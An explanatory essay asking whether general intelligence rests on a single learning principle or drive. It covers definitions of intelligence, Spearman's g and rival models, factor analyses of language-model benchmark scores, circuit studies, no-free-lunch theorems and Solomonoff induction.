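# Does General Intelligence Rest on a Single Learning Principle or a Shared Drive?

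## What would it mean for one principle or one drive to explain general intelligence?

General intelligence is the capacity to reach goals in many different tasks and environments, including unfamiliar ones. The same person can learn to cook, do algebra and negotiate rent. Some recent AI systems also have a broad range of abilities. For example, a single language model can write a computer program and translate a letter from French. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning have long asked whether one thing explains this breadth. Some candidates are principles of learning, such as preferring simple explanations or constantly predicting what comes next. Others are motives, such as curiosity or a wish for control.

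In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gave a definition that AI researchers still use: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that perceives and acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. Chollet (2019) notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this definition summarizes about 70 earlier ones.

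Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that even humans are truly general, and they call artificial general intelligence a flawed concept. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, agrees that human intelligence is not universal but treats generality as a matter of degree. A person who loses to a chess computer can still learn vastly more kinds of things than it can. The essay also says that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. Asking what explains breadth requires only that some systems be broader than others.

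Chollet warns that playing chess well may not be evidence of a machine's intelligence, because its builders can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice data. People who play well had to learn chess with abilities they could have used for other tasks, so their skill is some evidence of their intelligence. Chollet would rather measure how efficiently a system learns new skills.

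### The terms, in a game with two coins

Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a small game that can also illustrate the remaining terms. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins. Before they settle, the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. A correct guess wins both coins.

A *task* is a problem with a standard of success, in this case guessing well. The *reward* is a number the player receives after each step, here 1 dollar or 0. A *reinforcement learner* is a system that tries to maximize its total reward over the long run. With two fair coins, it should always guess one head, which is right half the time, while either other guess is right a quarter of the time.

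Suppose both coins come up heads on each of the first ten tosses. "These coins favour heads" fits what the player has seen, but so does "these coins show heads ten times and then tails forever". Most people would bet on the first, though the ten tosses alone can't justify that choice. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data equally well. An *objective* is the quantity that a learning process works to raise or lower, such as total winnings or the number of wrong forecasts. A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that changes a system in response to experience so that its objective improves. For example, a player might keep a tally of outcomes and guess the most common one. A *drive* is an internal state or signal that makes a person, animal or machine pursue some outcomes rather than others, as when one player wants the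 money and another wants to know whether the coins are fair.

### Four claims that come apart

People who say that one thing explains general intelligence may mean any of the following.

- One bias: a single preference among generalisations, for instance a preference for simplicity, lets a learner generalise well in every domain.
- One objective: a system that improves a single quantity far enough, for instance its accuracy in prediction, becomes competent at nearly everything.
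- One learning algorithm: the same procedure does the improving, whatever the subject.
- One drive: a single motive stands behind the pursuit of all the different goals.

None of these implies the others. In the coin game, a player who wants to win and a parent who wants to lose to a child can use the same tally. Players who all want to win can keep a tally, weigh the coins beforehand, or copy a neighbour who is doing well.

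In real systems, one learning method can serve many objectives. Nearly all neural networks learn by backpropagation, a procedure that works out how each connection should change to reduce an error. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe it as the method that unites the whole family. Engineers use it to reduce many kinds of error, from mislabelled photographs to wrongly predicted words. Networks with the same objective can also learn different mechanisms. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied small networks that learned a kind of abstract arithmetic, and the researchers had to examine many of them to see all the different mechanisms that produced a single behaviour.

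How many objectives an agent has depends on how we describe them. Legg and Hutter observe that an animal in training has a fixed goal in the narrow sense, perhaps more treats, and a flexible one in the broad sense, because the trainer decides which trick earns the treat. Variants of the algorithm AlphaGo used to master Go later broke records at chess and excelled at Atari video games. We can accurately describe them as having one objective (reward) or several (winning at Go, winning at chess, scoring points). The reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising some reward, relies on the narrow sense, and we can learn little from it about a particular agent until someone specifies what earns the reward.

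A single drive could be at most part of an explanation of general intelligence, which would also have to include some capacity to learn. A taste for treats, for example, explains why a dog attends to its trainer, but not how it works out which movement the trainer wants. An engineer's objective also doesn't automatically become a machine's drive. Training lowers a language model's error at predicting words, but this doesn't show that the finished model pursues accurate prediction, or pursues anything.

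Measurements of intelligence also mix motive with ability. Experimenters can't tell a rat what a test is about, so they guide it with food. Legg and Hutter point out that this makes it hard to separate solving the task from working out what the task is. One could add that a rat may fail a maze because it isn't hungry.

### Description, sufficiency and actual cause

Each of the four claims comes in three strengths. The weakest is that behaviour can be *described* as following the principle. A stronger one is that the principle would be *enough* to produce the competence. The strongest is that the principle *actually produces* it in the people, animals or machines in question.

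Suppose a player bets on how many heads two coins will show, and always guesses one. If the coins are fair, maximising winnings would be sufficient to produce these guesses, but he might also guess one because it is his lucky number. We could test this by replacing the coins with a pair that nearly always lands two heads. Given enough tosses to learn from, a player who maximises winnings would change his guess to two, while a superstitious player would keep guessing one even though he usually loses.

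A good fit between principle and behaviour is evidence for a descriptive claim, but good fits are easy to find. Legg and Hutter say that, with a little imagination, seemingly any game, challenge or test fits their framework. They add that it describes only the roles of agent and environment and leaves open how either works. Such generality is useful in a definition but would be a defect in an explanation. A descriptive claim gains some support when someone states the principle in advance and it rules out behaviour that could easily have occurred.

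One can support the claim that a principle is sufficient by building a system that has the principle and little else, or by proving a theorem about such a system, and then seeing how many tasks it masters. But it is hard to show that the system has little else. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) suggest thinking of built-in biases as "training data in disguise", since more data can make up for weaker biases. A system with one simple objective and an enormous dataset may therefore owe much of its breadth to the dataset. Even if the objective did suffice, people might have become competent in a different way.

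Showing that a principle or drive actually produces general intelligence requires an intervention. Removing or altering the supposed cause should reduce competence across many tasks, and reduce it more than removing an equal amount of something else would. Researchers can switch off parts of a neural network or block a chemical signal in an animal's brain. To test a drive, they can satisfy it beforehand and see whether learning slows on all tasks or only on those that offer that particular reward.

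The strongest version matters for generality in particular, even if the weaker ones predict behaviour well enough. An example from *If Anyone Builds It* shows why. Alice, new in town, memorises her routes to the hardware store, the grocery and the office, while Beth studies a map. On Alice's usual trips the two behave much alike, and Alice may even be faster. But if both are sent without directions to an address neither has visited, Alice will struggle. The difference in mechanism matters on unfamiliar tasks, which are central to the definition of general intelligence.

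### A few principles or a long list

Goyal and Bengio hypothesize that a few principles could explain human and animal intelligence, without an encyclopedic list of heuristics (rules of thumb that each work in certain cases). They compare these principles to the laws of physics. Knowing the principles would not be enough to predict what a brain will do, and imitating human intelligence might still take a great deal of computation.

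Goyal and Bengio list seven inductive biases that neural networks already use. Convolution, for example, makes a network treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. They propose six more, mostly modeled on human conscious thought, including the assumptions that changes in the world usually have a few local causes and that any one piece of knowledge involves only a few variables. A list of thirteen biases would be far shorter than an encyclopedia, but it would still be several biases rather than one, and they leave open how to combine them efficiently in one system.

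Whether intelligence appears to rest on a few principles or many heuristics also depends on whether one examines how a system learns or what it has learned. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one unified algorithm, and that they recall facts by adding together the contributions of several independent mechanisms. Yet a model acquires all of these through the same general kind of training. A few principles may govern the learning even if theResult is many heuristics, so evidence for either is not evidence against the other.

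### One model, or many models in one box

The word "one" in "one AI model" is similarly ambiguous. In a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Hewitt, Thomas and colleagues discussed GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained only to predict the next word but that could also do simple arithmetic and write code. They described a spectrum of ways a model might work. At one end, it has a modest set of general mechanisms, such as ones for comparing quantities or assigning meanings to words, that it uses for many tasks. At the other, it is a large collection of independent experts housed in the same model. They thought it unlikely that the parameters GPT-3 used for arithmetic were closely related to those it used to translate English into French.

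Fishman and Hancox-Li apply this spectrum to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Engineers first built it for translation, then found that it also worked on images and speech, and many researchers welcomed this as a unification of their field. Unification in science often explains something, as when the kinetic theory of gases accounted for several gas laws that had looked independent. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that a shared design doesn't explain success across tasks in this way unless the tasks also share mechanisms inside the trained model, and that if the model amounts to many models "glued" together, each success would need its own explanation. In 2022 they thought it was unclear which end of the spectrum the new models were closer to.

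Researchers can now test this directly, at least in small models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits, which are small sets of a network's parts that are causally responsible for a behaviour. They used five models with two to four billion parameters each and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school-science questions. They set the activity of each task's circuit to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on that task and on the other five. When the circuits were made of large parts (whole processing blocks and attention heads), removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task about as much as removing its own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. When the circuits were made of single neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy far more than removing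 any other task's.

I do not think the first half of this result is enough on its own to show shared mechanisms, because a block can be vital to both addition and science questions while different neurons inside it serve each. A more serious problem is that the two methods often disagreed about which parts belonged to a circuit. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks.

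Counting circuits can also mislead in the other direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a grammatical task and found that circuits with different wiring could nearly always stand in for one another, with a transfer efficiency of 0.94 to 0.99. Circuits with different wiring may therefore implement the same mechanism. Hewitt and colleagues had proposed a better test than overlap, which is to find the mechanism a model uses to add two bare numbers and then check whether the model also uses it when the same sum appears in a word problem.

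### Measuring breadth without assuming a cause

The discussion so far rests on the assumption that something underlies the breadth and needs to be found. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that people who evaluate AI systems can drop that assumption. They distinguish *generality* (a system should do well across many tasks), *stability* (some fixed set of tasks can represent the rest) and *realism* (a real inner capacity, intelligence, produces the scores), and keep only generality.

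In their notation, f_M(t) is the performance of model M on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution over tasks. Generality is the expected performance:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[ f_M(t) ]

Realism adds a hidden list of k numbers, I(M), and for each task a function g_t that turns the list into a score:

E_R(M) = E_{t∼Q}[ g_t(I(M)) ]

Anyone can compute the first quantity without believing in the second, but they must choose Q, and a different choice can change how the models rank.

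In one thought experiment, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for average performance across the sports and gets a flexible robot. The second focuses on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and discovers that no finite I(M) can satisfy the three sports' conflicting demands. That result is too strong as stated, because a list of three numbers recording the score in each sport satisfies the formula. Realism is a substantial claim only if k is much smaller than the number of tasks. Whether a small k fits is an empirical question, close to the one psychologists ask about the general factor, the statistical component shared by scores on many different mental tests.

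An average can also hide whether a model fails on hard tasks or trivial ones, so Dhar and colleagues add a measure of how tightly a system's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. This measure captures the regularity of a system's performance but little about how much difficulty it can handle. Taken literally, their formula rates a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1, and nothing beyond, as nearly three times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 2.

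The argument holds up well as advice on measurement, because one can record how many tasks a system does, and how reliably, while staying neutral about why. Dhar and colleagues also make the bolder claim that intelligence is not what enables generality. They argue that overlapping demands among tasks, together with inductive biases that work for many tasks at once, could produce broad competence without any unified capacity called intelligence. But a shared inductive bias is one of the four candidates for a common explanation. If it turned out to be responsible, a single principle would explain the breadth, even if no one called it intelligence.

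## Do correlated test scores show a single underlying ability?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. People with large vocabularies, for example, are on average better at puzzles made of abstract shapes. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, the *positive manifold*. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, reported it in 1904 after studying school test results and estimates of intelligence. As de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2020) recount, he proposed that the correlations come from one general dimension, which he called g, and that most of the remaining variation in each test comes from a factor specific to that test, which he called s.

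*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews evidence that this pattern recurs across test batteries, populations and cultures, and that g predicts how people do at school and at work. Krakauer also distinguishes two meanings of g. *Psychometric g* is a regularity in test scores, which anyone can compute. *Psychological g* would be a single capacity inside people that causes the regularity. Candidates for it include Spearman's "mental energy", the speed or efficiency of nerve cells, and a particular network of brain regions. Psychologists disagree about psychological g, though they mostly agree about psychometric g.

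### How to extract a general factor

Suppose 1,000 people take ten tests. A researcher first rescales the scores so that each test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 10. She then looks for the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most from person to person:

G = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v₁₀z₁₀

Here z₁ is a person's rescaled score on test 1, v₁ is the weight on that test, and the squared weights must add up to 1. This sum is the *first principal component*. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations, and dividing that eigenvalue by 10 gives the component's share of the total variance. If the tests were unrelated, the share would be about 10%. If every pair correlates at r, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 9r, so a correlation of 0.5 gives an eigenvalue of 5.5 and a share of 55%. In human test batteries, the first component typically accounts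 for 40 to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer.

If all the correlations between tests are positive, the first principal component can always be given positive weights on every test. Such a "general" component therefore summarizes the positive correlations without explaining them.

Factor analysis is closely related to principal component analysis, but it splits each score into a part that the tests share and a part specific to one test, and builds its factors from the shared part only. If ten tests all correlate at 0.5, a single factor accounts for 50% of the total variance and 100% of the shared variance, while the first principal component accounts for 55% of the total variance. A researcher could truthfully report any of these percentages for the same data, and studies of AI models differ in which measure they report.

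Researchers often use *parallel analysis* to decide how many factors to keep. They generate sets of random scores for the same number of people and tests, and keep only the factors that are larger than those in nearly all of the random sets.

### Spearman's explanation and three rivals

Spearman argued that the tests correlate because they have a common cause, g. If half of the variance in every test comes from g and half from something specific to that test, every pair of tests will correlate at 0.5.

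Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without any common cause. Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent elements, so that being strong in one makes a person no likelier to be strong in another. Each test draws on a random half of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500. Any two tests then have about 250 elements in common, and

correlation ≈ 250 / 500 = 0.5

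With ten such tests, the first component accounts for about 55% of the variance, which is within the usual human range, and each of the other nine accounts for about 5%. Yet no element is general, because each contributes to only about half of the tests, and only a little to any of them. Here g is roughly a person's total strength over all 1,000 elements. This result requires a large overlap between the tests. If each test drew on a random tenth of the elements, the correlations would be about 0.1 and the first component would account for only 19% of the variance.

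Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different rival in 2006, called *mutualism*. Here the abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. A child with a good vocabulary gets more out of a maths lesson, and a child who reasons well can guess what new words mean. In a simplified version of their model, each ability ends up at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + m × (the sum of the other abilities)

where Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach by itself, and m is the strength of the help. Let the Kᵢ vary independently and equally from person to person. With ten abilities and m = 0.075, the final levels correlate at about 0.5, and the first component again has about 55%. Small amounts of help are enough because each ability receives it from nine others, directly and indirectly.

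*Process overlap theory*, which Kovacs and Conway published in 2016, resembles Thomson's model but makes the overlap uneven. Many tests need executive processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. Each test also needs processes particular to its domain, such as rotating shapes. The executive processes act as bottlenecks: a person who loses track of half the problems can solve at most about half of them, however good she is at rotating shapes. Tests correlate because they share these bottlenecks, and because there are several of them, the theory doesn't need a single general ability.

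Spearman's model, Thomson's model and the mutualism model produced the same table of correlations in these examples, so no analysis of that table could tell them apart. Nor can the high correlations between g factors from independently built test batteries, which Krakauer cites as above 0.95, though they seem to favour a single cause. If each test drew on a random half of Thomson's 1,000 elements, the total scores of two 20-test batteries would also correlate at about 0.95, because each battery as a whole would sample nearly all the elements.

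The models predict different effects of training. If children practise one ability for years, mutualism predicts that their other abilities will slowly improve too. Thomson's model predicts improvement only on tests that share the elements they practised. Spearman's predicts no wider effect unless the practice raises g itself. Effort could also be a common cause of the correlations, since a bored test-taker may do badly on everything.

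### What a factor across people leaves out

Whatever its explanation, g describes differences between people, which can be a poor guide to what happens within one person. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up will make more mistakes.

If 1,000 exact copies of one person took ten tests, their scores would differ only by luck. The scores on different tests would not correlate, and g would disappear from the data, though each copy could still cook, do algebra and negotiate rent. Any mechanism that everyone has to the same degree would likewise contribute nothing to g. This would be true even of a single learning algorithm responsible for everything people can do, if all human brains used it equally well.

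Test scores can also correlate without a shared mechanism. Children at good schools may learn more French and more geometry than children at bad ones. Scores in the two subjects would then correlate, even if each child used entirely separate mechanisms to learn them. So g bears mainly on why some people are more able than others across many tests, and has little bearing on why people in general can do so many things.

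Researchers have also given batteries of tests to animals. Krakauer cites evidence for g in mice. Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2024) describes a reanalysis of four cognitive tasks in cleaner fish. All four tasks loaded positively on one factor, which accounted for 19% of the variance. This must be a figure for shared variance, because the first principal component of any four tasks accounts for at least 25%. If the tasks contributed equally, they would correlate at only about 0.19, and the first principal component would account for about 39%. These correlations are weak, and hunger or boldness might explain some of them. Some researchers use results like these to study how general intelligence evolved, but Thomson's argument applies to fish as much as to people.

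### AI models as test-takers

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of problems with a scoring rule) as a test. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) did this with 591 models and 12 tests. Scores on the tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Most of those models are now obsolete, but later studies with newer ones have found the same pattern.

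Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe the models as showing "achievement" rather than general intelligence, because the factor seemed closer to accumulated knowledge than to reasoning about new problems. Gignac and Szodorai, in *Defining Intelligence*, had described artificial general intelligence as a reflection of the variance that AI systems' performances share. This description has the advantage of matching how psychologists define g, but it also has an odd consequence. If every company released an identical model that could do any job, the models' performances would not vary, so there would be no sign of general intelligence by this measure.

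The 2026 analyses found even more dominant factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) measures creativity in 83 models across six areas, including humour, storytelling and science. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance. It correlated with knowledge and reasoning but was separable from both.

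Beaty and colleagues also compared models with people on five creative tasks, and found that creativity was more general in the models. A model that did well at one task was more likely than a person to do well at the others. The 81.5% isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because the score for each of the six areas was an average over several datasets, and averaging removes some of the noise that would otherwise weaken the correlations.

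*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a lower figure. It combined many benchmarks from 2023 onwards and found that the first principal component explained about half the variance in scores. A second component was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Many models lacked scores on many of the benchmarks, so Epoch estimated these from the scores of similar models, which makes the exact percentages less certain.

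### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. He divided models into four periods and, for each period, computed the first principal component of scores on the benchmarks MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs).

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Share of first component |
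|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Krakauer thinks that every ability had risen together until then because companies were all building larger models and training them on more data, and that the companies then began to specialise.

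The samples are far too small to establish this. The first component fell from 92% in a sample of eight models to 64% in a sample of four. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for parallel analysis, and treats the result for the last period as descriptive. When he shuffled the scores of seven models so that the benchmarks had no real relationship, the first component still reached 64% by chance about one time in twenty, and it would do so more often with four models.

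Krakauer's somewhat better comparison adds a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The comparison covers seven models in each of the two middle periods, and the first component's share of the variance falls from 92% to 77%. Krakauer calls this real divergence between models, because each period is too short for much general progress to distort the result. But seven models is still very few. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 across seven models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.96. Parallel analysis finds a general component in both periods, but it doesn't test whether that component weakened.

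Krakauer also reports that after he removed the general component, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative. He takes this as evidence of trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. But much of this negative correlation follows from the arithmetic. His five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so removing the component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to roughly zero, so a model above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. Krakauer's remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and those of five equally weighted benchmarks would average −0.25 whether or not any trade-offs existed.

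Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated positively (0.59), as did arithmetic word problems and programming (0.53). These correlations suggest that there are narrower groups of abilities below the general factor, as there are in people.

Larger and newer samples don't show a collapse. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026 that lists many models several times, at different levels of reasoning effort. Among the 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis again supported a single factor. But these entries span a longer time than Krakauer's periods, which makes the factor look stronger.

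### Release date and model size

If children aged 5 to 15 took ten tests, the older children would do better on nearly all of them. The scores would correlate strongly even if they were unrelated among children of the same age. Comparing AI models from different years creates the same problem. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with almost as much agreement between different kinds of benchmark (0.68) as within one kind (0.79). But it cautions that correlations will be higher when the models span a wide range of release dates, because models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task.

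One can estimate how much release date contributes to these correlations by predicting each model's scores from its date and analysing only what is left over. Krakauer did this for 19 models on his five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all of the correlations remained positive. Zhu used a larger sample and measured the general factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common. Adjusting for date lowered that share from 74.5% to 59.6%. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on the general factor.

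Zhu rightly doesn't treat the effect of date as mere noise. Newer models have better data and training methods, and some of these improvements may make them more capable in general. But the adjustment does show that the unadjusted figure combines AI's progress over time with differences between models of the same date.

Differences in model size can also make test scores correlate. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of problem, such as detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and tracking objects as they are swapped. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and fell to 0.48 after he controlled for model size, measured by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and size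 explained nearly half of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a proxy for size.

Kearns then built a model in which size influences each ability directly. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. He also fitted a version that left size out and only rescaled the scores, to correct for lucky guesses and for the way scores flatten out near the top and bottom. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so controlling for size doesn't seem to be what removed the dominant factor. Whether there appears to be one dominant ability or two large ones can therefore depend on how one scales the scores.

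The effect of size also does not settle whether Spearman or Thomson explains AI models better. A larger network might have more of a single ability, or it might have room for more separate skills and so do better on most tests for the reason Thomson gave. The evidence that language models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics fits Thomson's account more easily, but it comes from only one kind of task.

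Many of the models in these samples are also closely related, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated test-takers would. Kearns's thousands of models come from 64 architectures, and Zhu's entries include the same model at different settings.

### Shared methods and shared targets

Krakauer suggests that the general factor is closer to a real mechanism if the correlations reflect language models' shared design or their shared objective of predicting text, and closer to a statistical artefact if they reflect shared training data. But something that all models share equally can't by itself make some models better than others, so the analysis can't detect it, as with the 1,000 copies of one person. Even if predicting the next word were the whole reason language models are so versatile, comparing models that all learned that way could not reveal it.

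Differences in training data can make test scores correlate. A company with more money can collect more and better examples of law, chemistry and programming, and its model will score higher on all three even if learning one doesn't help with the others. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and train their models to do well on them.

Epoch AI suggests that the general dimension might be "deep" or "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on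 programming and long tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

The number of factors also depends on which benchmarks and models the researchers choose. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 with 29 models and 27 tasks. Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026 with 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a more permissive rule for keeping factors. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changing populations of models and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little of what a mind can do. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses individual questions from six benchmarks and describes three factors: quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. The researchers set the number of factors themselves, choosing three because the result stayed stable when they split the data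 at random. Each factor was closely tied to particular benchmarks, though, and may partly reflect how those benchmarks' questions are posed.

A single factor can miss useful information even when parallel analysis supports only one. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. With simple linear methods, which predicted best, using several factors worked better than using one. On the four benchmarks meant to represent paid work, the gain was small, a reduction of about 0.037 in squared error for scores with a variance of 1. This gain reversed when he used methods based on decision trees. So one number captures most of what these benchmarks measure, but probably not all of it.

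Tests from outside the usual set provide a harder check for a general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models versions of three tests that psychologists use to assess people. In one, the test-taker has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes needlessly. In another, the test-taker sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. In the third, Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker picks the shape that completes a pattern. Raven's is a standard measure of people's ability to reason about new problems. The models' average over all three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, as we would expect if there were a general factor. But scores on the picture version of Raven's hardly correlated with the benchmark average (0.09). Ten models are too few for either figure to be precise, but the second suggests that the general factor in AI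 might look weaker if benchmark sets contained more visual puzzles.

Epoch proposes looking for more unusual tests like this, which developers haven't trained for. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Researchers could avoid this problem by training identical copies of a model on different skills and checking whether each copy's other scores rise, an experiment nobody can do with people. Developers already spend heavily on training for particular industries, but Epoch notes that the spending alone doesn't show whether each skill has to be paid for separately or whether practice in one industry improves performance in others.

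## Can one inductive bias work for every task?

Practice in one industry can improve performance in another only if the learner's inductive bias, or way of generalising, suits both. An inductive bias that suited every task would be a very simple explanation of general intelligence. But in 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a theorem that seems to rule out such a bias, one of several results known as *no-free-lunch theorems*.

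Suppose that berries differ in colour (red or green), size (large or small) and skin (smooth or rough), which makes eight kinds. A forager has tasted six of them. The three red kinds were sweet and the three green kinds were sour. She hasn't tried the large smooth red berry or the large smooth green one. Either could be sweet or sour, so four completions fit everything she has tasted. Here is how three ways of guessing would score on the two untried kinds:

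| Truth about the untried red and green kinds | Guess by colour (sweet, sour) | Guess against colour (sour, sweet) | Guess that both are sweet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sweet, sour | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Sweet, sweet | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Sour, sour | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Sour, sweet | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Any other method would also average 50%, because a guess about either berry is right in exactly two of the four completions. Wolpert showed that the same holds for every learner and every yes-or-no labelling problem, when accuracy is measured only on inputs the learner has not seen and all possible labellings count equally in the average. Counting them equally amounts to assuming that a fair coin toss set the label for each kind of berry, so the first six berries carry no information about the last two.

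### Real tasks are not a random sample

The standard reply is that the real world isn't like that. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this reply precise by using Kolmogorov complexity to measure structure. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of data is the length of the shortest computer program, in a fixed language, that prints it. A short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself can print the results of a million coin tosses.

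Nearly all possible data are like the coin tosses. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs at least 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 512 can be compressed by even 10 bits. Wolpert's average is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless data, from which no one could learn anything. Real data seem more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of photographs and of several tables of data. Even with the network and decompression code included, the compressed labels usually took up much less space than the originals, which would almost never happen with random labels.

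We know from experience that real tasks have structure, but experience can't justify a bias from scratch. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, treat each past problem as a single observation and the next problem as the unseen input. The same counting argument then applies to sequences of problems. If all sequences are equally likely, a learner can't infer anything about the next problem from those it has already solved.

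They make the same point about evolution, using hypothetical creatures that each have a fixed response to each of 19 situations. Each situation has 19 possible responses, and only one lets a creature survive. If the first generation contains every possible set of responses in equal numbers, three days of selection leave the survivors no better prepared for a new situation on day four, and only 1 in 19 will live. Real evolution presumably started with a bias, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

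Nobody can prove, without assuming something about the tasks, that a bias will work. But explaining general intelligence doesn't require such a proof. If real tasks share some structure, and people and machines have a bias that matches it, that match would explain their success, even though it wasn't inevitable.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed what is still the most ambitious candidate for a single bias. His predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and gives each one a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. For a sequence x, the total weight is

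M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x (leaving out programs that merely add unused bits to another). The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is M(x1) / M(x).

Suppose the data are ten 1s, "print 1 forever" takes 20 bits, and "print ten 1s, then 0 forever" takes 30. The first program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs that fit, the predictor would give another 1 a probability of 99.9%.

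*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that if any computable process generates the data, even a partly random one, the method's predictions will converge with probability 1 on that process's true probabilities. The method also limits how far its losses can exceed a rival's. If a forecaster loses 1 bit for giving the actual outcome a probability of 50%, 2 bits for 25%, and so on, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor will never exceed a rival's by more than roughly the length of the rival's program, however long the sequence gets.

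No computer can run this method, because finding all the programs that fit would require knowing which programs will eventually produce more output, and no algorithm can work that out in general. Hilary Putnam gave the essential argument in 1963 for why a cleverer design can't get around the problem. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 50%. A computer can generate this sequence too, but the predictor will never learn it. Every learner that anyone can build therefore fails on some computable patterns.

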